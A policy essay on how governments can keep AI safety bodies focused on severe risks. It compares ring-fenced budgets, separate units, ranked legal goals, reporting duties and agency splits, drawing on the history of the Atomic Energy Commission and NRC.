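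So far, the law seems to have done more to protect the office's attention to severe risks than routine work has done to reduce it. But autumn 2026 was an easy test, because the attack on Hugging Face had put severe risks in the news and the rules that will produce most product cases do not yet apply. We will learn more after December 2027, when companies must follow the first high-risk rules and national authorities start sending complaints about violations. The number of models the office has tested by then and the size of its safety unit will be better evidence than the number of letters it has sent.

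### Australia's institute: broad from the start

Australia gave its AI Safety Institute a wide remit from the start. It covers both risks from a model's capabilities and harms to people when organisations use AI. The government announced the institute in November 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding. Its job is to monitor and test new AI systems and share what it learns with ministers and regulators. Unlike the AI Office, it can't fine companies or compel them to cooperate.

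If the government spreads the money over four years, the institute will have about A$7.5 million a year, or roughly US$5 million. Based on IFP's estimate of the cost of a technical employee, this would pay for about 14 people, although Australian salaries may be lower. If half worked on severe risks, Australia would have a team of seven, compared with about 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

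The institute never had a narrower mandate, so we can't measure whether breadth weakened its work. A government with so little to spend might not have created an institute for severe risks alone. But seven people could not cover biology, cyberattacks and loss of control in any depth, so the institute will have to rely heavily on other countries' tests. Australia has access to some of these through the international network of institutes, which it joined a year before announcing its own institute.

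## Ways to protect severe-risk work inside a broad body

The legal duties in the AI Act have helped protect the AI Office's work on severe risks, but they don't specify how many people must work on it. Governments can try to protect such work with reserved funding, a separate unit, a legal ranking of goals or a duty to publish. They can also move it to another body. Much of the evidence comes from the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both developed nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split it in 1974, and its regulatory side became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

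### Ring-fenced money

A funder can ring-fence either a share of the budget or a fixed sum. Suppose a body has £100 million and must spend at least 40% of it on severe risks. Ministers then cut the budget by 20%. The table compares the 40% floor with a rule that reserves a fixed £40 million, and also shows a case in which the budget grows. It assumes that managers spend only the minimum on severe risks.

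| Budget | 40% floor: severe risks | 40% floor: other work | Fixed sum: severe risks | Fixed sum: other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million | £40 million | £60 million | £40 million | £60 million |
| £80 million | £32 million | £48 million | £40 million | £40 million |
| £120 million | £48 million | £72 million | £40 million | £80 million |

After the cut, the floor falls to £32 million. The fixed sum stays at £40 million, but the other work loses a third of its money. A fixed sum does worse than a floor when the budget grows or costs rise. If costs rise by 3% a year, £40 million buys about 14% less after five years.

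A funder could reserve 40% of the body's budget or £40 million, whichever is larger, for severe-risk work. If the budget fell below £100 million, the other programmes would absorb every further cut, so the governments and ministers who care most about those programmes would have good reason to oppose the rule.

Managers can get around either rule by changing what they count. They might label a fraud team as severe-risk staff because it also tests safeguards, or charge more of the rent to the protected budget. The IAEA charges shared costs to each programme, which makes verification's share of the budget look larger, though we don't know of any intent to inflate it. A minimum can also become the normal amount if managers who would have spent half the budget on severe risks decide that 40% is enough.

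If money for safety research isn't reserved, an agency can spend it on other work, as the AEC did. By the late 1960s, the AEC's experts feared that if a large reactor lost its cooling water, the core could melt and break through the containment building, the last barrier against a release of radiation. The AEC planned a test reactor in Idaho to study such accidents. But according to a short history by the NRC, it diverted money from this project and other safety research to the fast breeder reactor, which its leaders hoped would provide almost unlimited energy. The AEC's own regulatory staff complained, as did the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts.

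In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a simulated core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break in the system without reaching the core. The experiment did not closely resemble a real reactor, but the result was alarming enough that the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, for the first time asked the White House budget office for more money for this kind of safety research. A ring-fence would have stopped the earlier transfers, but not the delays caused by weak management and a change in the test reactor's design.

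### A separate unit with its own head

A body can also give severe-risk work its own staff and a head who reports directly to the body's leaders. This can be necessary even where everyone works on safety. The AEC's regulatory division had to prevent both reactor accidents and the theft of plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb. The AEC conceded that skilled terrorists might need only 44 pounds of plutonium to make one. An internal study found the protection against theft "entirely inadequate", partly because it received less attention than reactor safety. *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill to split the AEC, adds that the staff responsible for preventing theft were scattered among three directorates.

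The senators proposed a separate bureau for protecting nuclear materials, with a director equal in rank to the directors for reactor safety and research. They also removed the single director of regulation between the staff and the commissioners, so that each director could take a problem directly to the commissioners. The final law created three such offices and an executive director for operations, and the new agency added two more offices in its first year, according to the NRC's *Annual Report 1975*.

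It is hard to say how much the new office achieved. The AEC and then the NRC considerably tightened the rules for guarding plants and transporting nuclear materials. But the AEC had started before the split, and a wave of terrorist attacks, including the murder of Israeli athletes at the 1972 Olympics, had increased concern about theft.

A separate unit needs its own managers, and its specialists are less available to colleagues elsewhere. It can also end up ignored, as UNDP's early environmental unit was. Leaders can weaken it without abolishing it by leaving posts empty, lending its staff to other teams or lowering its head's rank, as WHO did with its emergencies programme.

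### A legal ranking of goals

Legislators can write into law which of a body's goals comes first. For example, the EU treaties make price stability the primary objective of the European Central Bank, which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. The bank must also support the EU's general economic policies, but only where this does not endanger price stability.

Campaigners and politicians have argued for years about whether central banks' mandates leave room for work on climate change. The environmental group WWF said in a statement on EUbusiness, *MEPs endorse a climate role for European Central Bank*, that central banks had tended to treat the environment as outside their mandates. It welcomed a vote by the European Parliament's economic committee for a report that placed climate action within the European Central Bank's mandate. WWF argued that climate change could destabilise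 the whole financial system, and that central banks are responsible for keeping markets and prices stable. Opponents argue that elected governments should decide which industries to discourage, and that a central bank with many goals may hesitate to raise interest rates when it needs to.

The ECB has since taken up climate work, but in a form that fits its primary objective. Banks that borrow from it must pledge assets as collateral, which it can sell if they fail to repay. A new carbon tax could reduce the value of an oil company's bonds just when the ECB had to sell them. The ECB therefore applies a "climate factor" that reduces the value it assigns to some of these assets. The reduction depends on the results of a climate stress test for the issuing company's industry, the company's own exposure to the shift away from fossil fuels, and the time left until the debt is due.

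The ECB (2025) justified the measure by saying that its lending to banks is a key instrument for keeping prices stable, and did not present it as a way to cut emissions. In Green Central Banking's *ECB adds climate to its collateral framework* (2025), Bruno De Conti of the campaign group Positive Money Europe used the same reasoning. He called the measure an important step towards fulfilling the primary mandate, and suggested adding biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse. As with the IMF's "macro-critical" subjects, it is hard to see which subjects this argument would exclude.

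The ranking therefore did not keep climate out of the ECB's work, but it may have helped keep the measure small. The factor took effect on 15 June 2026 for corporate bonds, which make up less than 2% of pledged collateral, according to Green Central Banking's *ECB expands its climate factor to shield the EU from climate-related shocks* (2026). The ECB (2026) has capped the reduction at 5% of an asset's collateral value, so applying the maximum cut to all these bonds would lower the total value of collateral by less than 0.1%. The effect will grow when the ECB extends the factor to company loans, at the end of 2027 at the earliest. But the ECB might have been just as cautious without a ranking, because a large change could have disrupted lending.

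A ranking would probably protect catastrophe prevention less well than it protects price stability. Statisticians publish inflation figures every month, so the public can see when the ECB misses its main goal, but nobody can publish such a figure for the chance of losing control of AI. If a law put severe risks first, managers could spend most of their time on fraud cases and still claim prevention was their priority, and outsiders would struggle to prove them wrong. A ranking helps most when two goals openly conflict, such as when a minister wants to delay a warning about a dangerous model to please its developer.

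The main drawback of ranking a body's goals is political. Supporters of a lower-ranked goal know that it will be overridden whenever it conflicts with the first one, so they have less reason to defend the body's budget.

### A duty to publish

Publishing figures doesn't reserve any money or staff, but it lets funders see when work on severe risks shrinks. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to keep its failed cooling experiments from the public and withheld information about them from the congressional committee that oversaw it. The AEC was under pressure to approve reactors faster, and bad news about safety could have weakened support for the breeder programme.

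When Congress created the NRC, it required the agency to report every year on its activities and findings in six areas, including safe reactor design, the theft of nuclear material and the disposal of waste. The first report listed the chapter that met each requirement and showed how the agency divided its staff and money among its offices. It also described embarrassing events, including a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in March 1975, which a technician started while looking for air leaks with a candle. The fire burned for over seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment.

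But an agency can write something under all six headings every year while moving staff from one area to another. General reports may also leave out what legislators most need to know. In September 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a letter to the NRC about a large overhaul of the agency's rules. The letter requested the staff hours spent on each of 27 rule changes, by office, and the cost in each fiscal year. The NRC's existing publications presumably did not include these figures.

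A legal duty is harder to evade if outsiders can sue to enforce it. From 1970 a new law required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. AEC officials worried that complying would take scarce staff away from more central tasks and delay licences. They proposed to rely on other agencies' environmental assessments, and to discuss environmental effects at licensing hearings only if one of the parties raised them. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and in July 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC's narrow reading of the law "makes a mockery of the Act".

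The judges in this case were protecting an added task, which shows that lawsuits can also take staff away from the worst risks. A body that fears being sued over paperwork will do the paperwork first. A duty to report how much severe-risk work was done would help that work more than a duty to produce long assessments, and it would take less staff time and reveal fewer secrets. For example, a body can report that eight people spent a year testing whether AI helps with biological weapons, and keep their findings private.

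### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

The most drastic protection is to give severe-risk work to a body that does nothing else. Critics of the Atomic Energy Commission had long said that letting one agency both develop and regulate nuclear power was "like letting the fox guard the henhouse". The diverted research money and the secrecy over the cooling tests strengthened their case.

Safety was only one reason for the split. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon wanted the country to produce all its own energy and asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants, presumably to speed up licensing. Support for separate agencies also grew among opponents of nuclear power and within the nuclear industry, which had its own concerns. Congress combined these aims in one law, which set up the NRC and a second agency to develop all forms of energy.

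The Senate committee's own figures show that the AEC's regulatory division had been growing fast, even though the committee called it "weak and undernourished". The table shows the division's budget and its share of the AEC's combined spending on developing and regulating civilian reactors. The number of plants includes those that companies had only ordered or announced.

| Fiscal year | Regulation | Share of combined spending | Plants |
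|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | $9 million | 3.8% | 104 |
| 1972 | $27 million | 9.4% | 177 |
| 1974 | $54 million | 14.0% | 247 |
| 1975 (proposed, before the split) | $68 million | 13.4% | 297 |

Between 1969 and 1974, the budget for regulation grew sixfold while the number of plants more than doubled. Spending on regulation and its share of the total budget were therefore rising well before Congress acted, so we can't attribute all later growth to the split.

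Budget officials planned to give the new regulator $125.4 million for operating costs in its first fiscal year, compared with the division's $54.4 million the year before. About $53 million of the new budget appears to be for safety research that the AEC's development side had managed. Without that research, the budget was about $72 million, only slightly more than the $68 million already proposed for regulation. The split's main financial effect was to protect research money by taking it out of the control of the people who wanted to build breeder reactors.

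Staff numbers followed a similar pattern. The regulatory division had 1,400 people in 1974, and the NRC had 2,006 by June 1975. But the AEC had already asked for 1,745, so a fairer measure of the gain is 261 people, or 15%. Even this overstates the increase in safety staff, because the NRC also took over research managers and needed its own administrators. The NRC had 2,199 people by December 1975, and its budget rose from $148 million in fiscal year 1975 to $222 million in 1976.

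Besides any effect on budgets, independence meant that officials whose main aim was to develop nuclear power could no longer easily overrule the regulators' safety judgments. Less than two weeks after the NRC opened, inspectors found hairline cracks in safety pipes at several plants, and the NRC ordered inspections of 23 reactors within 20 days.

However, the NRC was also keen to issue licences quickly. Its first annual report describes letting companies begin construction an average of seven months sooner than before, and a plan to cut the usual wait for a first decision from about 20 months to 16. The multitask model predicts this focus on speed even for a body with no duty to promote the industry, because licences and months are easy to count.

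On 28 March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted after a valve stuck open and operators reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not given primary consideration to overall safety. One NRC commissioner thought the agency was still trying to nurture a growing industry. In practice, according to the report, staff could finish licensing each plant without solving a safety problem if they classed the problem as "generic", meaning that it affected several plants.

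The AEC's regulatory division had supplied nearly all of the NRC's staff, so old habits probably survived the reorganisation. The accident shows that even a separate regulator can neglect the worst risks. It does not prove that the split failed, because nobody knows how a combined agency would have performed.

A president can also push a regulator back towards promoting its industry without merging it with another body. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is now rewriting its reactor rules under an executive order to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. A letter to the NRC's chairman supports efficient regulation but questions whether the agency has studied how so many changes together would affect safety.

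Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC is narrowing the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards so that members concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The heads of the NRC and the committee both defend this as a better use of its expertise, and it could give members more time for the most dangerous problems. But serious dangers can also arise in familiar technology. In the 1960s the committee was the first to warn that a melting core could breach containment, and the reactors in question were mostly larger versions of a familiar design.

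### What separation costs

Stronger separation makes it harder for managers to move people and money to other tasks, but also makes it harder to share knowledge and win political support. The table compares the five designs on this trade-off.

| Design | What it protects | What remains exposed | Effect on knowledge and allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-fenced money | Spending | What counts as severe-risk work | Staff can still share knowledge; other programmes may resent the rule |
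| Separate unit | Staff and access to leaders | Rank, vacancies, loans of staff | Some loss of contact with colleagues |
| Ranked goals | The first goal in open conflicts | Everyday use of staff time | Supporters of other goals have less reason to help |
| Duty to publish | Outsiders' ability to notice a shift | Anything secret or vaguely defined | Little loss |
| Separate body | Budget, staff and decisions | Pressure from the government | Largest loss of both |

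When Congress split the AEC, regulators' access to technical knowledge was a serious problem. The AEC owned technical facilities worth $9.7 billion, and most of these went to the new development agency. The AEC's regulatory division had one laboratory, worth $1.7 million. The Senate committee tried to limit the damage by guaranteeing regulators access to the development agency's information and laboratories, and by giving them authority over some experimental reactors so that they could learn about new designs early.

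The two sides still depend on each other's knowledge. Wilkinson (2026), in *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*, reports that companies may now support a licence application with reactor data from the Energy and Defense Departments. This avoids repeating work, but some lawmakers had worried about it, and the regulator's independence now depends partly on how carefully its staff check other agencies' results.

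Biber also cautions against splitting an agency when its goals compete for the same resource, such as land, because the new agencies have to coordinate constantly. If the government creates another agency to settle their disputes, that agency faces the original problem of balancing many goals. Carrigan, studying offshore royalties, also found that separate bureaus could lose track of each other's data. In AI, several testers may make repeated requests to the same developer, and each may see only part of the danger. The UK will have this problem if AISI and the separate biosecurity lab do not share what they learn about biological threats.

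The evidence on political allies is more mixed. In the late 1960s the AEC refused to regulate the hot water that nuclear plants discharged into rivers. It believed the law let it regulate only radiation, and it feared that cooling equipment would make nuclear power less competitive. The refusal helped turn ambivalent environmentalists into strong opponents of nuclear power. An agency can therefore lose support by defining its job narrowly, although in this case critics also suspected the AEC of protecting the industry.

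On the other hand, the NRC survived without a promotional role. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), both it and the Energy Department, which had absorbed the development agency, withstood efforts to dismantle them in the early 1980s. However, a regulator is hard to abolish when an industry needs its licences, and an AI institute that only runs voluntary tests would not have that protection.

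Splitting the body therefore makes most sense when its other task is to promote the companies it checks, because a ring-fenced budget does little to stop managers from overruling a safety decision. When the added task covers a related hazard, such as ordinary cybercrime, ring-fencing the budget for severe risks and publishing staff figures would preserve most of the shared expertise and cost much less than a split.

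### Figures that would reveal dilution

None of these protections is worth much if outsiders cannot check whether managers are following them. To make dilution visible, a body would have to publish the following every year:

- spending on severe risks, in money and as a share of the total, with earlier years recalculated whenever the definition changes
- staff hours on each severe risk, with technical specialists counted separately and people on loan counted where they actually work
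- the number of specialist posts that are vacant, and how many specialists left
- the number of severe-risk tests and investigations that staff planned, finished and postponed, even if the results are secret
- each new task the body received, with the money and posts that came with it
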